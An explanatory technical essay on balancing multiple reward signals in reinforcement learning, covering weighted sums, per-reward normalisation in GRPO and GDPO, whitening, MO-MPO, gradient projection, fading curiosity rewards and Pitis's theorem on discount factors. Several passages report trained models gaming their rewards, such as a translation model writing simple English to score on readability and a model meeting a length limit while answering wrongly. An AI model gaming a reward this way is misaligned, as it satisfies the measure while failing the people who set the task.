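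| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume (maximum 801.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Across eleven settings of the weights, the weighted sum produced only two useful behaviours, finding the nearest treasure and finding the farthest, as the geometry predicts. These two solutions out of ten still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of outcomes the solutions cover. A designer who relied on that score could easily miss that the weighted sum had found no compromise between the extremes.

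The qualification about coin tosses applies to these results too. With discounting, the nearest treasure has a value of 1 and a time penalty of 1, and the farthest has a value of 18.61 and a penalty of 8.64. An intermediate solution that the Chebyshev method found in some runs has a value of 13.71 and a penalty of 8.33. An agent that went for the farthest treasure on 72% of its trips and the nearest on the rest would average the same value with a penalty of only about 6.5. That mixture is better on average, so the weighted sum's omission of the intermediate solution matters if someone needs a decent treasure from every trip.

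The Chebyshev method should in principle reach solutions where the front curves inwards, so its score of three is disappointing. Shah and Jeewa note that it isn't guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal solution. A likely reason is that this kind of learning calculates a policy's value by adding rewards step by step, and the largest shortfall can't be summed that way. Both weighted methods also found solutions during training that they later lost.

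The order reversed in the other environment, Four-Room, which has three types of object to collect and whose true Pareto front is unknown. With 64 weight settings and 800,000 steps each, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38 and the Chebyshev method 49. The weighted sum also found more solutions, although the paper reports the counts inconsistently, as 14 and 11 in the discussion and 12 and 9 in the results table. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. The weighted sum's solutions clustered around collecting one type of object, the red circles, while the Chebyshev method's were more varied but had difficulty earning high rewards for all three types at once.

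## Why a drive's weight is not its influence on learning

The weights in a weighted sum determine which policy is best, but an agent has to find that policy by trying things and comparing the results. A drive with a large weight can still contribute almost nothing to those comparisons. This is signal dominance, and much of it is explained by arithmetic, unlike the corner solutions in the ten-hour example.

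In policy-gradient methods, a common way to train language models and robots, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and the program scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A reward that is the same in every attempt therefore cancels out, whatever its weight. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward hardly varies among the responses a language model is likely to give, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning is slow.

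Suppose a curiosity reward and a mastery reward are independent and both have a weight of 1, but their standard deviations across attempts are 0.1 and 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the sum is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, and curiosity supplies about 1% of it. If the program standardises each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, each has a variance of 1 and supplies half of the total. Raising curiosity's weight to 10 would also make the shares equal, so standardising amounts to choosing the weights automatically.

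### Adding first or normalising first

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalise the total within the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$, and $A_j$ is the response's advantage. Dividing the total by one number leaves curiosity's share at 1%. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation. In the example, the correlation is about 0.10 for curiosity and 0.995 for mastery. Standardising each reward before adding them makes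 both correlations 0.71.

They saw this affect behaviour when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One model trained with GRPO earned a near-perfect readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. In the Chinese version, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after training with each reward standardised. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language also fixed this, reducing GRPO's figure to 1.2%.

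A reward can also have high variance just because it is noisy. In a simpler test, Ichihara and colleagues had an agent choose among 50 options using three rewards that all favoured the same options but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned most from the noisiest reward. It failed to learn the other two or learned them slowly, although the least noisy one identified the best option almost exactly.

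Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order of operations. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

Finally, it normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

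The GDPO paper mainly argues that GRPO loses distinctions between reward combinations, rather than that one reward dominates. Suppose two attempts can each earn 0 or 1 for each of two drives, and one attempt earns nothing. If the other satisfies one drive, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it satisfies both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. It gives the same pair for totals of 1 and 2. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.7071 for one drive and ±1.4142 for both, so satisfying both drives produces a stronger update.

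Normalising each drive's reward before adding them can still erase differences between attempts. Liu and colleagues describe three attempts that earn 1, 1 and 0 for one drive and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. They state that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but with equal weights they are zero, because the two normalised rewards cancel in every attempt.

In their tool-calling test, a small language model had to call software functions. A correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and a format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.18% to 32.81% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 80.66%. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation at all did well on correctness during training but ended with 0% correct format. Other groups have since compared GDPO with GRPO, including Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*,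 and Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*. The results are mixed:

| Test | Accuracy, adding first | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B model | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| Liu and colleagues, AIME mathematics, 1.5B model | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding average, 1.5B model | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding average, 7B model | 47.28% | 48.88% |
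| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics average, 4B model | 38.99% | 13.41% |

The last row is a case of behavioural dominance. The model kept nearly 98% of its answers within the length limit, which earned one reward, but got most of them wrong. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step, and that version scored 38.75%, almost the same as adding the rewards before normalising. So separate normalisation alone can't explain the collapse. The batch step may be involved, although Liu and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

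Even when two rewards have the same scale, a model can favor the easier one early in training. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests, a model received 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached a full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped. For a larger model, halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. An agent rewarded for curiosity and mastery could have the same problem, because opening an unfamiliar door is easier than learning to juggle.

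Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than changing its weight. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also support making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. None of four GDPO variants beat such a baseline, but this is weak evidence because one was unstable and another ran out of memory. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) keeps GDPO's separate normalisation but adjusts each objective's weight according to how saturated it is.

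### Keeping a running scale

An agent that explores over one long life may never repeat a situation, so it may have no group of attempts to compare. Instead, it can keep a running estimate of each reward's scale. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) presents a well-known method for this called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

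PopArt trains a network to predict a normalised return $n$, and the program recovers the ordinary value as $\sigma n + \mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running centre and scale. Updating these statistics would change every value, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to keep the values the same. For example, if $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 10, a prediction of $n = 2$ would give a value of 20 instead of 2, so the adjusted layer outputs 0.2. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the normalisation to policy updates, so that an agent learning several tasks doesn't favour those with large scores.

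A program that combines several drives needs separate statistics for each. The PopArt comparisons in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) kept separate statistics for each value output. The paper also suggests that when an agent has only one value output, Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, already neutralises many differences in scale. Adam adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, which can correct the scale of a total, but it can't recover the ratio between curiosity and mastery once the program has added them together.

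### When two drives move together

Standardising rewards puts them on the same scale but does not remove the correlations between them. Suppose an agent receives standardised rewards for surprise, information gain and company, each with a weight of 1. Surprise and information gain have a correlation of 0.8, and company is independent of both. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so its standard deviation is about 2.14. The covariance of surprise with the sum is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so their correlation is 1.8/2.14, or about 0.84. Information gain has the same correlation with the sum, but company's is only 1/2.14, or about 0.47. The two curiosity rewards together account for 78% of the variance, rather than the two-thirds they would account for if all three rewards were independent.

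A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, since Gruaz and colleagues measured 0.87 or more for this pair. Negative correlations, such as those they found for empowerment, have the opposite effect. If empowerment and surprise had a correlation of −0.5 and company were independent, empowerment and surprise would each have a correlation of about 0.35 with the sum, and company would have one of about 0.71. The two opposed drives would partly cancel, so company would dominate despite having the same weight and scale.

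Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, proposed a correction. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of correlations between the rewards and $\hat A$ the list of standardised rewards. The method first computes

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} \hat A$$

and then takes the weighted sum of $z$. Statisticians call this whitening. The components of $z$ are uncorrelated with one another, and each stays as close as possible to its own reward. Without whitening, a weighted sum with weights $w$ in effect applies weights $\Sigma^{1/2} w$ to these components. In the example with surprise, information gain and company, the effective weights are 1.34, 1.34 and 1. Whitening makes all three equal to 1 by reducing the weights on surprise and information gain to about 0.75.

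Even so, the rewards' correlations with the whitened sum are about 0.77, 0.77 and 0.58, because surprise still overlaps with information gain. Olaleye and colleagues accept that whether any correction is needed depends on what the weights mean. A designer who values surprise and information gain for separate reasons has no reason to discount either, but one who included both as rough measures of curiosity is counting it twice.

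Whitening can also reverse a drive. With two rewards of weights $a > b > 0$, the reward with weight $b$ gets a negative weight whenever the correlation between them exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In one mathematics test, a format reward was given only for correct answers, so its correlation with the correctness reward was about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. By the same formula, an agent with a weight of 1 on surprise and 0.3 on information gain would learn to avoid information gain if the correlation between the two were 0.87.

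The results give little reason to take this risk. In tool calling with three rewards, whitening had a higher average weighted reward during training than GDPO, 1.130 against 1.089, and was ahead in all seven runs. With four rewards, it was ahead in all three runs, by 3.9% on average. With two rewards, it was behind in all seven. The gains didn't carry over to new prompts, where whitening's accuracy was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 with three rewards, which was not a significant difference, and about 0.03 lower than GDPO's with four. The method also normalises across the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately with three or four rewards. They advise designers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. For an agent with two measures of curiosity, a single curiosity reward with a single weight is simpler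 and can't reverse either measure.

### Limiting each drive's effect on the policy

Another approach controls influence through the policy itself. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called MO-MPO, which gives each objective a limit on how far it may move the policy. The agent learns separate action values $Q_k$ for each objective under its current policy. Each objective then gets its own improved distribution over actions:

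$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

A small $\eta_k$ concentrates the distribution $q_k$ on the objective's best actions, and a large one leaves it near the old policy. The program chooses $\eta_k$ so that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q_k$ from the old policy stays within a limit, $\epsilon_k$. It then fits one new policy to all the distributions. Multiplying a reward by 20 also multiplies $\eta_k$ by 20, so $q_k$ doesn't change. The designer sets priorities through the relative sizes of the limits, and a limit of zero switches an objective off.

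Abdolmaleki and colleagues first compared MO-MPO with a weighted-sum version of the same algorithm on a task with three actions and two objectives. With rewards of similar size, both methods learned similar policies. When the rewards for one objective were 20 times larger, the weighted sum chose that objective's best action even when its weight was 0.1 and the other objective's was 0.9. The larger rewards did not change MO-MPO's choices. MO-MPO also learned policies that divided their choices between two actions, whereas the weighted sum quickly settled on one.

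MO-MPO kept its advantage in two harder tasks. In one, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When the energy penalty was 10 times larger, the weighted-sum policies no longer ran well, but MO-MPO's still did. In the other, a real robot arm had to insert a peg without straining its wrist. The weighted-sum policies at first learned only one of the two objectives, while MO-MPO improved on both throughout. The weighted sum scored higher in a motion-capture task with five mostly compatible objectives, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues thought MO-MPO's movements looked closer to the recordings.

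Abdolmaleki and colleagues also used Deep Sea Treasure, where Shah and Jeewa's weighted sum had found two of ten solutions. In their experiment, the weighted sum found eight and MO-MPO found all ten. But their treasure values were different, and they expected that a better choice of weights would have let the weighted sum find all ten. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether MO-MPO can reach compromises that no weights favour.

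The limits are easier to set than weights because they don't depend on units, but they don't correspond to any fixed weighted sum. A designer therefore can't directly specify that one unit of mastery is worth two units of company. Finding a suitable balance can also take many training runs with different limits.

### When updates pull in opposite directions

Two drives can have equal influence and still undo each other's learning. Each reward has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, since a small step along one then lowers the other reward. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, deal with this by removing the part of one gradient that opposes the other:

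$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 0) for mastery and (−1, 1) for curiosity. Their sum is (0, 1), and a small step in that direction leaves mastery unchanged. If mastery has priority, the formula changes curiosity's gradient to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1). A small step in that direction improves mastery and leaves curiosity unchanged, since the gain and loss for curiosity cancel. The original version of the technique, PCGrad, treats all objectives alike. Munn and colleagues gave rewards for completing the task priority over penalties for things like wasted energy, and used PCGrad's symmetric rule within each group.

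On 13 standard robot tasks, their method earned a higher average reward than ordinary training in 10, and the average improvement across the tasks was 4.6%. (The percentage is the difference between the two scores divided by their average.) The gains tended to be larger in tasks with more conflicting pairs of rewards. In a humanoid running task with added objectives for energy use, stride, hip height and arm position, the average improvement was 79.7%. As the number of objectives grew, ordinary training tended to produce a policy that served only one of them, which is behavioural dominance. A similar set of throwing tasks improved by only 2.6%.

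Without a priority order, the improvement in running fell to 30.5% and throwing became 65% worse than with ordinary training. A designer combining drives therefore still has to decide which one gives way, and that decision changes the final policy. At the optimum of a weighted sum of two drives, their gradients are exact opposites. Projection then removes the lower-priority gradient completely, so the policy moves towards the other drive's optimum. Projection also leaves compatible gradients at their original lengths, so a large reward can still dominate a small one when their gradients are compatible.

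### What normalising throws away

The main objection to normalising each reward is that it changes the goal. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect gives reward $k$ a weight of $w_k / \sigma_k$ on each prompt, where $\sigma_k$ is reward $k$'s standard deviation within that prompt's group. The designer's stated weights therefore no longer describe what the agent maximises, and the real weights vary from one prompt to the next. For this reason, Munn and colleagues chose not to standardise each reward. They divided all the advantages by the same number, which preserved their ratios.

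Standardising does the most damage when a reward is nearly constant. Suppose one attempt earns 10 units of mastery reward and 5.00 units of social reward, and another earns 0 and 5.01. Standardising each reward within the pair gives the first attempt +0.7071 for mastery and −0.7071 for social reward, and the second attempt the reverse, so the total advantage is zero for both. The agent learns nothing from a difference of 10 because a difference of 0.01 now counts equally. If the 0.01 is measurement error, standardising has amplified noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on this noise in GRPO, where the variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. MO-MPO can have the same problem because it stretches small differences in action values until they reach the objective's limit.

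Jiang and colleagues instead treat rewards that vary more as better signals. They multiply each standardised reward by its standard deviation before adding, which reverses the earlier division by that standard deviation. The advantage they compute is therefore the ordinary summed reward minus its average, with a new divisor. Hu and colleagues also keep the ordinary sum and change only the divisor, because a single large reward can determine most of the usual one (91% in their example with three rewards). Within a group, neither method changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. Yet each beat GDPO in its own paper's tests, by 42.19% to 13.41% with Jiang and colleagues' 4B model and by 51.49% to 48.88% with Hu and colleagues' 7B model.

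These tests used rewards that already had sensible scales. Jiang and colleagues' rewards all ran from 0 to 1, and Hu and colleagues had chosen weights for seven coding rewards by hand. Intrinsic rewards rarely have such scales. A designer who adds bits of information gain to units of company has usually not decided that one bit is worth one unit, so the relative size of the two rewards means little and dividing it out loses little information. But differences within one drive are meaningful. For example, a surprise of 2.3 when a door sticks should count for more than a surprise of 0.1 when it opens.

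Dividing each drive by its own long-run scale removes accidental differences between drives while preserving the variation within each one. Ichihara and colleagues tried a similar method, using averages and standard deviations fixed from earlier data. It prevented the translation failure and worked almost as well as normalising each group, which they took as a sign that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every prompt. The method needs representative data, though, and a scale measured early in training will no longer fit a curiosity reward that fades as the agent learns.

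Such a scale also doesn't produce balance by itself. In the ten-hour example, if the hours spent on each activity vary equally across attempts, the standard deviations of the three rewards have the ratio 3:2:1. Standardising the rewards then has the same effect as using weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. These weights make all three drives affect learning equally, but they give the agent no reason to prefer one split of its time over another.

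## Drives that fade or look to different time horizons

Fixed weights don't keep two drives in a fixed balance, even if a designer starts with the right scales, because curiosity rewards usually shrink as the agent learns and many other rewards don't. Suppose each visit to a room gives a curiosity reward of 10 divided by the square root of the number of visits so far, and mastery gives 1 per step. The curiosity reward is 10 on the first visit, 2 on the 25th and 1 on the 100th. It is larger than the mastery reward until the 100th visit and smaller afterwards, even though the weights haven't changed. In a building with 50 such rooms, an agent that divided its visits evenly would need 5,000 visits to reach the same point, so the timing also depends on the size of the environment.

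Intrinsic rewards fade at different rates, and some don't fade at all. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under mild conditions information gain goes to zero as the agent's model settles. For a typical smooth environment, they give the rate as

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/k)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe states and actions, and $k$ measures how smoothly outcomes depend on them. With $d = 2$ and $k = 2$, a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as many observations. If $d$ rises to 8, it takes a million times as many. A count-based bonus like the one in the example needs only 100 times as many visits. Prediction error may never fade where outcomes are random, as with the noisy TV, and empowerment can also stay high indefinitely.

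Caron and colleagues also proved that when information gain is added to a task reward, the agent's values converge to those for the task reward alone. They count this as an advantage because they want exploration to serve the task. But it is a drawback for a designer who wants curiosity to last, because mastery slowly comes to dominate the agent's behaviour, and the agent pursues only mastery once it has nothing left to learn from the environment.

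Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation corrects mismatched scales, but it also largely undoes this fading. Suppose we divide the curiosity reward for one room by the standard deviation of all that room's rewards so far. At the 100th visit the standard deviation is about 1.32, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.76. At the 10,000th visit it is about 0.24, so a reward of 0.1 becomes 0.41. Between those visits the original reward falls by 90%, while the rescaled reward falls by less than half.

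Dividing a curiosity reward by the standard deviation of only recent rewards cancels its fading completely. Suppose two rooms give curiosity rewards of 1 and 0.5 after 100 and 400 visits. After 10,000 and 40,000 visits, the rewards fall to 0.1 and 0.05, but rescaling restores the original gap. The agent is drawn to the less familiar room as strongly as ever, although it has little left to learn there. Fixing the scale early therefore suits a designer who wants curiosity to give way to mastery. A running scale makes curiosity last, but it also amplifies any noise that remains after the agent has learned what it can.

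### Two value estimates

An early way to handle such differences was to estimate the value of each reward separately. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, worked mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their curiosity reward comes from two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output for the images the agent sees. The second network's error is larger for unfamiliar images, and this error is the reward. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the second network never has to predict a random event.

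The program computes one return from the task rewards and another from the curiosity rewards, trains a value estimate on each, and adds the two:

$$V = V_E + V_I$$

Here $V_E$ is the value of future extrinsic (task) reward and $V_I$ the value of future intrinsic reward. Estimating them separately lets the two returns cover different periods. The task return stopped when the game ended, but the curiosity return continued into the next game. If the curiosity return also stopped there, an agent that lost its last life would lose all its future discoveries, so it might avoid a difficult jump to a secret room. If the task return continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

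The two rewards also had different discount factors. Raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so that points hundreds of steps away still counted, greatly improved the agent's score. Then raising the curiosity reward's discount factor as well made the score worse. Estimating the two returns separately did not help by itself, since a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the game and shared a discount factor.

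The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human player. But the two drives were still poorly balanced. Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Elsewhere, the task reward was too strong. To finish the level, the agent had to save two keys for the last two doors, but using them on nearer doors earned points immediately, and curiosity offered too little reward for saving them.

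### A family of weights

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, objected to the fading because it leaves an agent no reason to return to a state that has lost its novelty, even if that state leads somewhere unexplored. Their curiosity reward is the product of two factors. The first is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the visits to similar states during the current game, so it resets each game. The second is based on the random-network error and limited to between 1 and 5. As a state becomes familiar over many games, this second factor falls to 1 and stays there.

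A reward that never fades would influence the agent for ever. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to represent 32 policies, each with its own reward:

$$r_i = r_E + \beta_i\, r_I$$

The weight $\beta_i$ ranged from 0 to 0.3. The policy with $\beta_i = 0$ received no curiosity reward and used a discount factor of 0.997, while the policy with $\beta_i = 0.3$ used 0.99. The network takes the weight as an input, so a user can turn curiosity off after training by setting the weight to 0.

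In Pong, an agent trained with a single curiosity weight averaged −9.4 points, below the human score of 14.6. In the family of 32 policies, the one with no curiosity reward ($\beta = 0$) averaged 19.6. The family also beat the single policy in four of six hard exploration games, where rewards are hard to find. But in Breakout it averaged 533, compared with 864 for the single policy, and Badia and colleagues suspected that the curious policies were interfering with the others inside the shared network. On the hard exploration games, a maximum curiosity weight of 0.3 worked better than 0.2 or 0.5, and the right value depends on the scale of the game's points.

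*Agent57* (2020) added a selector, called a meta-controller, which uses each policy's recent scores to choose which one gathers the next experience. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and two other games, it first favoured curious policies with low discount factors and later moved to less curious ones with higher discount factors. Curiosity therefore faded at a pace that suited each game, without a schedule from the designer. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built its agent on the same curiosity reward, family of policies and selector.

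The selector works because it can use an Atari game's score to decide which policy is best. An agent whose only rewards are curiosity, mastery and company has no such score. The designer could rank its policies by a weighted sum of the three drives, but would still have to choose the weights. Using a family of weighted sums doesn't remove corner solutions either, so in the ten-hour example variety would come only from switching between policies.

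### A weight that adjusts during training

Later work adjusted the weight within a single training run. In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, introduced Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which lets curiosity influence the agent only if it costs no task reward in the end. The method maximises the sum of both returns subject to a constraint:

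$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

The right-hand side of the constraint is the best possible task return, which nobody knows in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. The mixed policy learns from the reward $(1+\alpha)\, r_E + r_I$, where $\alpha$ is a multiplier that EIPO adjusts.

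During training, the mixed policy and the task-only policy take turns acting, and each learns from the other's experience. The program then compares their task returns. If the mixed policy's return is lower, the program raises $\alpha$, which makes curiosity count for relatively less, and if it is higher, the program lowers $\alpha$.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this in a small maze. The task reward was at the top, and a corridor at the bottom held objects that changed position every game. The objects distracted an agent with a fixed curiosity weight, and it did worse than an agent without curiosity. With EIPO, $\alpha$ fell for the first 500,000 steps while the agent explored, and rose after a million steps, once the agent had found the reward.

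They also tested the method on 61 Atari games, using the random-network reward. They estimated the probability that one method beats another, so 0.5 means neither has an advantage. The ordinary fixed-weight method scored 0.49 against an agent without curiosity, while EIPO scored 0.65. EIPO also scored 0.59 against a method that reduced the curiosity weight on a fixed schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell near the end, which could not happen under a schedule that steadily reduces the curiosity weight. EIPO's advantage was less consistent with a different curiosity reward, possibly because they kept the settings chosen for the first one.

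These results show that EIPO protects a task reward well, but a drive protected in this way dominates the others. If mastery were the protected drive in the ten-hour example, the agent would have to practise for all 10 hours to reach the best possible mastery return of 20. Curiosity could help the agent discover how to practise, but the agent couldn't set aside any time for curiosity alone.

A designer could instead set a minimum amount of exploration and let the weight on curiosity vary. Caron and colleagues point out that adding a weighted curiosity bonus corresponds to maximising the task return while requiring a minimum amount of exploration. Enforcing that minimum would mean raising the weight as curiosity faded. Eventually the environment might not contain enough information to meet the minimum at any weight.

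### Learned weights

More recently, Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate small network with a memory to set the curiosity weight. At each step, the network receives the agent's latest action and its normalised task and curiosity rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Ziki trained the network by making pairs of small, opposite changes to its parameters and training a new agent with each version. The parameters were then moved towards the versions whose agents earned more task reward over their whole training.

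Ziki trained the network on two grid worlds, one where the agent had to unlock a door and one where it had to cross an empty room, then tested it on locked-door rooms of several sizes and on a task that also required picking up an object. At the end of training, agents using the network earned more task reward than agents using standard curiosity methods in every test environment. This suggests that a learned rule can carry over to related tasks, but all the environments came from one family of simple grid worlds.

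The evidence is weaker for agents with more than one intrinsic reward. Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026), in *SuS*, gave a language model one reward for keeping to a consistent strategy and another for surprising outcomes. They state that the program learns the weight of each reward during training. However, their algorithm takes the weights as inputs, and their listed settings are 1.0 for the first and 0.0 for the second, which would switch the second reward off. On 200 school mathematics problems, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 12.1% to 14.2%, or about four more problems. They report that removing either reward lowers accuracy, but the conflicting descriptions of the weights make it hard to know which mixture they tested.

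Both learned methods also depend on a task. Ziki's network learns how much curiosity is useful for earning task reward, and Kashirskiy and Makarov judge their mixture by correct answers. A designer can't use either method to determine how much curiosity is worth for its own sake.

### Drives with different discount factors

The balance between drives can also shift when no reward fades, if the drives discount the future at different rates. Suppose mastery has a discount factor of 0.9, curiosity has one of 0.5, and the agent starts with equal weights. A mastery reward one step away keeps 90% of its value and a curiosity reward keeps 50%, so mastery has 1.8 times the weight of curiosity. This ratio grows by the same factor with each further step, reaching about 19 for rewards five steps away. If the agent replans at every step, each new plan starts from equal weights.

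Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, showed how much trouble this can cause with an example about work and play. In terms of drives, the agent either practises or explores at each step. Practising pays 0.3 units of mastery reward and exploring pays 0.5 units of curiosity reward. The agent discounts each at its own rate and adds the results:

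| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Explore at every step | 1.00 |
| Practise at every step | 3.00 |
| Explore once, then practise for ever | 3.20 |
| Explore twice, then practise for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to explore once and then practise. For the first step, exploring is worth 0.5 and practising 0.3. For the second step, exploring is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and practising 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to practise. But when the second step arrives, an agent that replans compares 0.5 with 0.3 again and explores. It does the same at every later step and so follows the worst plan in the table. Curiosity dominates its behaviour, although each plan it makes assigns every step after the first to practising.

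### Pitis's theorem

Pitis proved that no choice of fixed weights can solve this problem in general. He started from four axioms:

1. Each drive, and the agent as a whole, has preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.
2. Preferences are dynamically consistent, which means that the agent ranks tomorrow's plans today in the same way as it will rank them tomorrow.
3. If every drive is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
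4. The rule for combining drives works for every set of drives that satisfies the first two axioms, and every drive can make a difference to the result.

Pitis also assumed that preferences depend only on the current state, and that at least three policies exist, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Under these conditions, no combined preference satisfies all four axioms.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences in their value for each drive, measured from the next step. Seen from now, those differences are $\gamma_1 D_1$ and $\gamma_2 D_2$. By Harsanyi's theorem, which follows from the first and third axioms, the agent's own difference is a weighted sum of the two. By dynamic consistency, it is also the agent's difference at the next step multiplied by the agent's own discount factor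 $\gamma$. Therefore

$$w_1 \gamma_1 D_1 + w_2 \gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If two plans score equally on the first drive, then $D_1 = 0$, and $\gamma$ must equal $\gamma_2$ because the second drive's weight isn't zero. In the same way, two plans that score equally on the second drive give $\gamma = \gamma_1$. The agent's discount factor would then have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

Random network distillation can have this problem because it adds a task value with a discount factor of 0.999 to a curiosity value with a discount factor of 0.99. The relative weight of the task reward grows about 2.5-fold over 100 steps and resets each time the agent re-evaluates its situation. Each policy in Never Give Up avoids the problem by adding the rewards first and applying one discount factor to the total.

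Giving all drives the same discount factor is also the easiest solution for many designers, since the theorem then doesn't apply. Pitis was partly concerned with robots that serve several people, who may have good reasons to differ in patience. The discount factor of an artificial drive, by contrast, is often just a setting that made training work better. A designer who chose 0.5 for curiosity for that reason has no principled reason to keep it, although experiments with random network distillation show that changing it can hurt performance.

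### Weights that remember

If the different discount factors do express what the designer wants, the agent's weights must depend on its history. Pitis's repair is to multiply each drive's weight by that drive's discount factor after every step:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, mastery's weight stays at 1 and curiosity's falls to 0.56 after the first step. Exploring is then worth 0.28 and practising 0.3, so the agent practises, as it had planned. The combined reward for the same action in the same state now depends on when the agent takes it, so the reward is no longer Markov. Adding one number per drive to the state lets the agent learn with ordinary methods, without storing the whole history. Pitis's argument doesn't determine the agent's own discount factor, and he warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work.

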